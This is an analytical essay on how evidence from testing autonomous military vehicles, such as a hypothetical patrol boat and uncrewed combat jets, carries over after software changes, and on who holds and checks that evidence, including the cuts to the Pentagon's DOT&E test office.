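The builder tests build B at sea in 60 daylight runs, and it passes them all. By the zero-failure formula, these runs rule out failure rates above 4.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whereas build A's 299 runs ruled out rates above 1 per cent. Build B may be just as good, but the navy knows less about it. A build that failed in 2 per cent of encounters, twice the limit established for build A, would still pass 60 runs in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

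Adding the two totals gives 359 clean runs and a bound of 0.8 per cent, but that assumes the new model makes no difference. Statisticians sometimes use a compromise called a power prior, which counts each earlier run as a fraction of a new one. The table gives the approximate bound for different fractions.

| Value of each build A run | Equivalent number of build B runs | Upper bound on build B's failure rate |
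|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 135 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 210 | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 359 | 0.8% |

The formula does not determine the fraction, so a builder who wants the 1 per cent bound will be tempted to choose 0.8 and look for reasons afterwards. A higher average score does not justify that choice, and neither does the two models' shared design. Build B's 60 clean runs do not justify it either, since a noticeably worse build could have produced them.

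Replaying the old runs provides better evidence. If the navy kept the sensor recordings, engineers can feed them to build B and compare its rudder and engine orders with those of build A. If the orders match throughout a run, a boat with build B would have taken the same path and recorded the same pictures, so it would have passed too. This assumes the same sensors and the same timing on the onboard computer. Once the orders differ, the rest of the recording is no longer reliable evidence about build B, because the boat would have been somewhere else.

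Suppose the orders match in 250 runs and differ in 49. Build B's new failures are most likely to be among the 49, so the navy should stage those encounters again at sea rather than drop them. At ten runs a day, this would take about five days. If build B passes them all, the navy has a reasonable case for counting 359 successes. Making 239 new runs instead, to bring build B's own total to 299, would take about 24 days.

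The builder must not have trained the new model on those recordings. Otherwise, build B could match build A on them and still do worse in new encounters.

The three views differ most here. Someone who holds the configuration view counts only the 60 runs and asks for the other 239. A defender of assurance cases would accept the replays if the author explained why they were valid and a sceptical reviewer could find no flaw in the explanation. Under the task-based view, build B could stay certified for following a drawn route, because that task does not use the classifier. It could avoid collisions only under close supervision until it had enough runs of its own.

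The replays would show how much this dispute matters. If only a few runs differ, the strict rule requires the navy to spend weeks at sea for little extra knowledge. If 200 of the 299 differ, build A's record is of little use, and the navy has to repeat most of the testing whichever view it holds.

### Moving software between aircraft

A navy or air force may also want to keep the software and change the vehicle. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. According to Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*, the Air Force has validated a common software architecture that lets Shield AI and RTX integrate their autonomy software into two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

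Some evidence remains valid when the software is moved to a different aircraft. If tests show that a program never plans a route through a forbidden area when it has the correct position, that result should hold on the new aircraft, provided that the program and its settings are the same. Simulated missions need repeating with the new aircraft's turning performance, fuel use and sensors. Measurements of the whole aircraft, such as how close it came to another jet or how quickly a person could take over, apply only to the combination of software and aircraft tested.

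A common interface lets both aircraft process a command to turn, but one may turn faster than the other. Suppose the navy installs the invented boat's software on a heavier hull that needs 120 metres to stop instead of 60. The safety monitor would stop the boat too late, even if every software file were identical. As with the Ariane 5 rocket, the software would rely on assumptions about a different vehicle.

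Evidence of a fault often carries over from one aircraft to another more easily than evidence of success. If the program chooses a dangerous route on one aircraft because of its own logic, engineers should assume it can do the same on a second until they have checked. A safe flight on the first aircraft is much weaker evidence that the second will fly safely, because the second may respond differently to the same commands.

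Testers can reduce the uncertainty by trying the software on several stand-in vehicles. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests starting with simulated aircraft, then small drones, then a modified fighter such as the X-62A, before the final aircraft. If engineers predict the result at each step and are usually right, they have better grounds for their prediction about the final aircraft. They would still need to fly the final aircraft, because each combination of software and airframe can have its own faults.

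### Drift without any edit

Evidence can also go out of date when nobody changes the software. The guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for stationary targets such as buildings, which aircrews later learned to use against moving vehicles. The crews could adapt their technique, but an autonomous system may have nobody aboard to do so, so its testers would have to find out whether it can handle the new task.

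Surroundings change too. A new marina might bring hundreds of paddleboarders into the invented boat's harbour, or a ferry company might introduce a type of vessel new to the classifier. Salt and scratches gradually blur the camera lenses. Opponents watch the boat and adjust their tactics, perhaps within days.

Counting close passes is a slow way for a navy to detect such drift. Suppose the boat has 500 encounters a month and usually comes within 100 metres of another craft in about five of them. If the true rate doubles, the expected count rises to ten. An alarm set at ten would go off by chance in about 3 per cent of normal months, and would fail to go off in about 46 per cent of months after the rate had doubled.

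Direct measurements can reveal some changes sooner. The invented boat passes the same navigation buoys on every patrol, so it can log the distance at which its cameras first detect each one. If the average falls from 900 metres in March to 700 in September under similar light, the lenses probably need attention before the boat misses a dinghy. The navy should decide beforehand how large a fall will suspend the boat's authority, because a busy unit may otherwise keep explaining away the decline.

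The guidebook recommends using red teams, people who deliberately try to make a system fail, to reveal new smuggling tactics that buoys will not. It suggests that they keep testing the system after it enters service. These exercises can disrupt patrols, but an opponent's first success against the system could do more damage.

### Systems that learn in service

Some systems may change themselves. The guidebook describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. It might then also avoid a passable dirt road. Nobody has released a new version, so there is no obvious moment to begin a change-impact analysis.

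The argument for barring such systems is strongest when they are weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules in combat is an obvious candidate, because by the time a commander uses it, it may behave differently than it did in testing before deployment.

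Opponents can also influence what an adaptive weapon learns. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej says they could distort the data through camouflage, deception and electronic warfare. If the invented boat learned from each patrol, a smuggler could pass it every afternoon in a fast motor boat with a false mast, behaving like a yacht until the classifier accepted the motor boat as one. Areej also warns that it could be hard to assign responsibility for a mistake among the commander, the operator, the developers and the certifying authority. She asks for limits on where adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring and reliable ways to deactivate them, but does not call for a ban.

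Defenders of learning in service reply that a navy can limit, monitor and reverse it. The boat might adjust only certain settings, repeat a fixed set of tests after each adjustment, and return to the certified version if it failed any of them. They can also argue against a ban by citing the guidebook's warning that an enemy may be able to exploit a fixed system because it behaves predictably.

This reply is convincing when the boat adjusts only a few settings. Suppose the radar learns how strong an echo must be to count as an object, within a range that testers have covered at both ends and at many points between. Every setting it can use is then close to one they have tested. Testers cannot cover the possible weights of a network in this way when a million of them can change. The fixed tests could miss a skill the network had lost, especially for rare situations, and restoring the old weights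 after a collision would be too late to prevent it.

A navy can get much of the benefit of onboard learning by training a copy of the boat's model ashore instead. The boat sends back its recordings, the builder uses them to retrain the copy, and testers examine it before anyone installs it. The boat will adapt more slowly, but each new model is an identifiable build that engineers can test and, if necessary, reject.

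### When a modification needs a new legal review

A weapon that passes its tests again after a change may also need a new legal review to determine whether a force could lawfully use it. According to Wood and Hamilton, the United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. They distinguish legal reviews from testing and from the senior review of autonomous weapons, although all three draw on the same evidence.

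The directive requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it does not define how large a modification must be to require one. Taken literally, the requirement could cover correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen. A practical rule would be to ask for a new review whenever a change affects a fact that the earlier legal conclusion depended on. These facts include what the weapon can attack, the damage it causes, how reliably it distinguishes military targets from civilians, and where the force intends to use it. If the lawyers list these facts in the first review, engineers can check the list during every change-impact analysis.

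Suppose the navy arms the hypothetical boat so that it can fire on hostile launches. That decision needs a full legal review and brings the boat under the directive's rules. The navy would later need another full review to let the boat fire on a new class of vessel or to send it from the open sea into a harbour full of fishing boats, but probably not to replace a radio with an equivalent one. If the navy retrains the classifier, it should at least send the new error rates to the lawyers, because a model that is better overall may be worse at recognising civilians. If the Pentagon adopted CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, the same questions would apply to updates to targeting software ashore.

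ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems calls for legal reviews of weapons within 10 days of reviewers receiving the information they need. Producing that information may take much longer. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a model can take longer than developing its successor, and that a defect found late forces engineers to rework every version built on that model. They propose placing military legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to give advice if the company wants it. An adviser could warn early that an update affects a legally important fact. But an adviser who works alongside the developer every day may come to share its hopes for the product, so a separate reviewer should still make the formal decision.

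That reviewer may also be under pressure to approve a modification. Vincent reports that, under the corrected version of the counter-drone memorandum, officials are to record any delay or denial of a request to use the equipment as a "risk of inaction". A reviewer who asks for more time will need to explain exactly which fact has changed since the last approval.

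## Who holds the evidence and who checks it

When a reviewer asks what an update to the hypothetical patrol boat has changed, the builder may be the only one who can answer. It holds the training pictures, the weights of every model it has trained and the logs of its own tests, while the certifying authority has only what the builder hands over. If the builder reports that its classifier labels 97 per cent of test pictures correctly, the authority can't tell from that figure whether some of the pictures also appeared in training, or whether someone threw out the hardest ones as too blurred to use. Either could happen without anyone lying, because the engineers who chose the pictures also had a delivery date to meet.

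### What the contract has to secure

A navy can obtain this evidence most easily before it signs the contract. In 1995 Britain ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters without securing the software documents and code that its assessors would need. The Ministry of Defence later could not show that the cockpit software was safe. The helicopters spent years in storage after delivery, until the ministry paid to refit them with an older cockpit design.

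The Department of Defense manual on operational testing, DoDM 5000.101, asks test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms. Besides the developer's configuration network, those terms should give testers access to:

- the training and validation datasets;
- the models, including their architecture and trained weights;
- the training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's own performance results;
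- documents on safety, on software and hardware assurance, and on mission performance;
- software emulations, which imitate a component, and interface control documents, which define the messages that components exchange.

With the last two, testers could feed the invented boat's control software a simulated ferry without asking the builder for help.

The manual directs testers only to "inform" contracts, but it requires the programme manager to make sure that the test team has the relevant datasets, the trained models and the data rights that go with them. Data rights determine what a government may do with a file once it has a copy. Under American procurement rules, the government usually gets unlimited rights in software whose development it paid for in full, but only restricted rights in software that a company developed with its own money. A navy with restricted rights could run the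 classifier, but might need the builder's permission before letting an outside laboratory take it apart.

A right of access can also fail in practice. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that government auditors found that US Air Force officials had difficulty getting data on the T-7A training jet in time, and that cybersecurity rules made large files hard to transfer. The invented navy's contract should therefore set a format and a deadline for each delivery. It should also require the builder to deposit a copy of everything with a third party, in case the builder goes bankrupt.

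### The trusted agent

Testers withhold some images from the builder so that it cannot tune the classifier to them. Under the manual, the programme manager and the test organisations set up a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test datasets and withhold the reserved ones.

For the invented boat, the agent might be a naval laboratory. It would collect recordings from the harbour, have people label the vessels, send some of the recordings to the builder and withhold the rest. It would also search the builder's training data for copies of the withheld recordings. This requires access to both collections, so the builder and the navy must each trust the agent with their secrets.

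The manual's procedures do not require the agent to be independent of the programme manager, who wants the boat delivered on time. A navy could instead let the certifying authority appoint the agent, and bar the agent's staff from working for the builder or its rivals for a few years afterwards.

### What a builder can show without disclosing everything

Builders have good reasons for secrecy, because a rival can copy a trained model in minutes, without the factory it would need to copy an engine. Governments also keep secrets from allies. In 2009 an American official said that the United States would not give the F-35 fighter's source code to any of the countries that had helped pay for the aircraft. An ally that buys the invented boat might likewise receive a certificate and a summary, but not the list of encounters the boat handles badly, because an enemy could use that list to defeat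 the seller's own boats.

Many questions need less than full disclosure.

| Question about the invented boat's classifier | Access needed to answer it | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that passed the tests? | Its fingerprint | Weights and training data |
| How accurate is it on new pictures? | Permission to run it on them | Weights and training data |
| Did the builder train it on the test pictures? | A search of the training data at the builder's site | Weights; no data leave the site |
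| Why does it mistake dinghies for buoys? | Weights, training pictures and labels | Very little |

The builder and the buyer could test the model on a sealed computer that neither controls alone. The builder loads the model, the buyer loads its own pictures, and the computer reports the model's fingerprint and its accuracy in each condition. If the model scored 97 per cent in the builder's tests but 88 per cent on the buyer's pictures of its own icy harbour, the buyer would know enough to refuse the boat without seeing the model's weights. The result would not show either side how to repair the fault, and the builder would need to see some of the pictures to find out.

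How much access an authority needs depends partly on how it approaches certification. If it certifies only the tested configuration, fingerprints and witnessed trials will provide much of the evidence it needs. An assurance case for a classifier relies heavily on claims about the training data, which a sceptical reviewer will want to inspect. Certificates that expire every six months require access for as long as the boat is in service, so a contract that ends at delivery is not enough.

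### Arguments about independence

Independent testers have less to lose from a bad test result than the builder, who earns money when the product passes, or the programme manager, who gains credit when it arrives on time. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, argued that the people who built a system may not tell you whether you tested it properly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025).

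The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, could not assess how Knifefish, an uncrewed submarine that hunts mines, would perform in new areas. Its trials met their stated objectives, but they took place in areas similar to those where the developers had trained and tuned the classification algorithm, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Criticizes Knifefish Testing Environment As Too Limited*. The pass results alone would not have shown this limitation. DOT&E also reported reliability problems in an uncrewed minesweeping boat, which the US Navy later said it had fixed, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Has Fixed UISS Reliability Issues In DOT&E Report*.

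Such cases show that independent testers find real faults, but not how many of those faults the services' own testers would have caught anyway. Independent testing also does not guarantee that faults will be fixed. The KC-46 tanker's refuelling camera system needed a substantial redesign, even though DOT&E was at full strength while the Air Force was developing and testing it.

The argument against a second set of testers is that it takes time, repeats work and competes for scarce experts. The armed services already have their own test organisations. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told the magazine that DOT&E added value but was "burdensome", and that reducing its scope might make some sense.

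Independent testers can avoid much of the duplication if they are able to help design the builder's trials and get their own copy of the raw logs. On the invented boat, they might choose 20 of every 100 encounters, without telling the builder which, and analyse all 100 themselves. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes something similar on a larger scale: reducing or even eliminating the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. That would save time, but if the builder ends up choosing the scenarios, the independent testers will check little more than its calculations.

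### The cuts to the American test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after several weapons had reached production or combat with serious faults. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025 cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives different figures: 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, and a target of 46, including 15 military personnel. The order also ended contractor support within a week.

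The later recovery to 45 posts was uneven. According to GAO, in January 2026 the cyber team had nine of its former ten posts, while the naval team, which would naturally oversee a boat like the invented one, had eight of its former fifteen.

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon said the cuts would also return the office to the role Congress intended and put more trust in the services. Vincent reports that former officials objected that the memo did not explain who had done the review, why 30 was the right number or where the savings figure came from. One warned that a smaller office might slow programmes down, which could happen if each test plan has to wait for an overworked reviewer.

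In a letter of August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the department had still provided no analysis to justify the order (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Both are Democrats and opposed the cuts from the start. But Congress as a whole had since required the department to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties. Military Times reports that the office missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

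GAO's audit describes the effects on staff, who took on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and lost access to test data for about two months. The central collection was held by a contractor, the research organisation IDA, whose work had stopped. A government can thus depend on an outside body for evidence that it paid for and owns. GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

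The effect on autonomous systems is harder to measure. The office closed two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. IDA's *Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies* describes a matching group of researchers whose support for DOT&E included methods for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Before the cuts, DOT&E was also developing test methods with specialists in autonomous vessels. In its latest annual report, DOT&E still lists autonomy and AI among the technologies that testers must keep up with and promises to overhaul the department's test policies and manuals, but it has fewer people to do this.

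Many new systems also come through the "middle tier" of acquisition, the faster route for prototypes. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts. Its staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests, though this does not show that any service has done so.

Sources disagree on how far the number of programmes under oversight fell. POGO (2026), a group that campaigns on government accountability, reports a drop from 251 to 152, while GAO reports one from 265 to 173. Neither pair of totals separates autonomous systems from the rest. To learn from the change, the department could compare the number of serious faults that users find after delivery in programmes that left the list with the number in similar programmes that stayed. The comparison would be imperfect, since the office may have dropped the programmes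 it was least worried about.

### The British market for outside assurance

A government short of testers can hire them. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines how far British organisations do so. The Alan Turing Institute produced the study with support from Imperial College London. It draws on official guidance, public information on the market, and 15 interviews with government and industry held between August and October 2025.

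The research found large differences in how the intelligence agencies, police forces and defence assure AI. The intelligence agencies adopted AI early and built their own assurance teams, which use outside tools only for specialised tasks. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has published the software it uses to store models and model cards, and each card passes a technical review and a policy review. Police forces buy more of their testing from outside suppliers. Defence has "pockets of excellence" in assessing technology generally, but interviewees described its AI assurance as immature and short of expertise and secure computing, and some called outside help critical.

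Like the certifying authority, outside firms often cannot see the training data or learn how the armed forces will use the system. Much of the work requires security clearances, which limits it to companies that already have them. Buyers have no certification scheme for identifying competent firms. Interviewees distrusted developers assessing their own systems, but one was also uneasy about assurance done entirely "outside of Crown control".

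Karner and colleagues recommend certifying assurance providers through bodies that understand the sector and publishing clearer requirements, including worksheets that list the evidence a supplier must produce. They also suggest longer contracts and trying outside firms on low-risk systems first. One interviewee proposed that the government set the criteria and thresholds, industry build the system and assure it against them, and the government then validate the result.

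That arrangement would suit the invented boat, provided the navy kept enough experts to notice a weak report. Fifteen interviews are a reasonable way to discover obstacles, but they cannot show whether outside firms find more faults than government testers. Some of the interviewees also sell assurance. A third party may be a separate company and still not be independent. Shipowners usually pay the classification societies that inspect their merchant ships, so a strict society risks losing customers. The navy could reduce that risk by choosing and paying the firm itself, and by publishing how many faults each firm missed.

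### What an outsider can learn from published evidence

General Atomics' YFQ-42A, one of the two uncrewed American jets that will fly with crewed fighters, is a useful test of how much evidence is public. One crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. According to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, the company traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, changed the software and resumed flights. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports the company's president as saying the fault lay in a newly designed autopilot. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes an earlier flight with separate software for mission autonomy, and Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026)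 describes a missile launch. The table compares these accounts with the six parts of an assurance file.

| Part of the file | What these accounts reveal | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised autonomy | An operator switched on autonomy from the ground and sent mission-level commands | The functions the aircraft may perform unaided, and the conditions on each |
| Tested baseline | The names of the aircraft, the autonomy software and the shared architecture | Versions or fingerprints, before and after the crash |
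| Scenarios and results | A flight of over four hours; a missile launch | The number of attempts, the measures and the failures |
| Transitions and interventions | Nothing beyond switching autonomy on | How often people took over, and why |
| Deviations and limitations | The autopilot fault and the fact of a software change | Whether earlier tests had hinted at the fault, and which tests the company repeated |
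| Approvals | Safety reviews took place before flights resumed | Who accepted the remaining risk, and within what limits |

The explanation of the crash comes from the company that built the aircraft. It may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it. By contrast, for a crewed aircraft that crashed in October 2025, the public has the findings of an Air Force investigation, which concluded that a student pilot had reached for the wrong fuel control (Scanlon, 2026, *Pilot shut off fuel supply, leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash*). The missile launch shows that the jet can release a missile from its internal bay, but not whether a person or the software selected the target.

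An official accident investigator can demand the logs, and a parliament can send members or staff with clearances to read a secret report. An ally has to negotiate for access. Everyone else depends on published material, which has become harder to get in the United States. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). Readers now need a Pentagon identity card to see them. The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses.

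That danger is plausible for new reports but much weaker for old ones, which anyone interested has had years to copy. In mid-August, POGO found that the files were still reachable on the department's website, although the links were gone, and published its own archive. It argues that the removal appears to break laws requiring an unclassified report to be produced and published online. Congress also uses the reports to decide what to fund, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

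Some findings never reached the public version. Inside Defense, citing a restricted edition, reported that the US Navy had failed to collect "substantial" amounts of performance data on its uncrewed minesweeping boat.

A navy could publish much of the evidence on the invented boat without helping a smuggler: the build's fingerprint, the number of runs and failures for each authorised function, the number of open limitations, and the name of the office that accepted the risk. It would withhold the conditions in which the boat fails. An ally or a parliamentary committee could then ask to see the full entry for a particular limitation, and could use the published number of limitations to check whether the navy had left any out.
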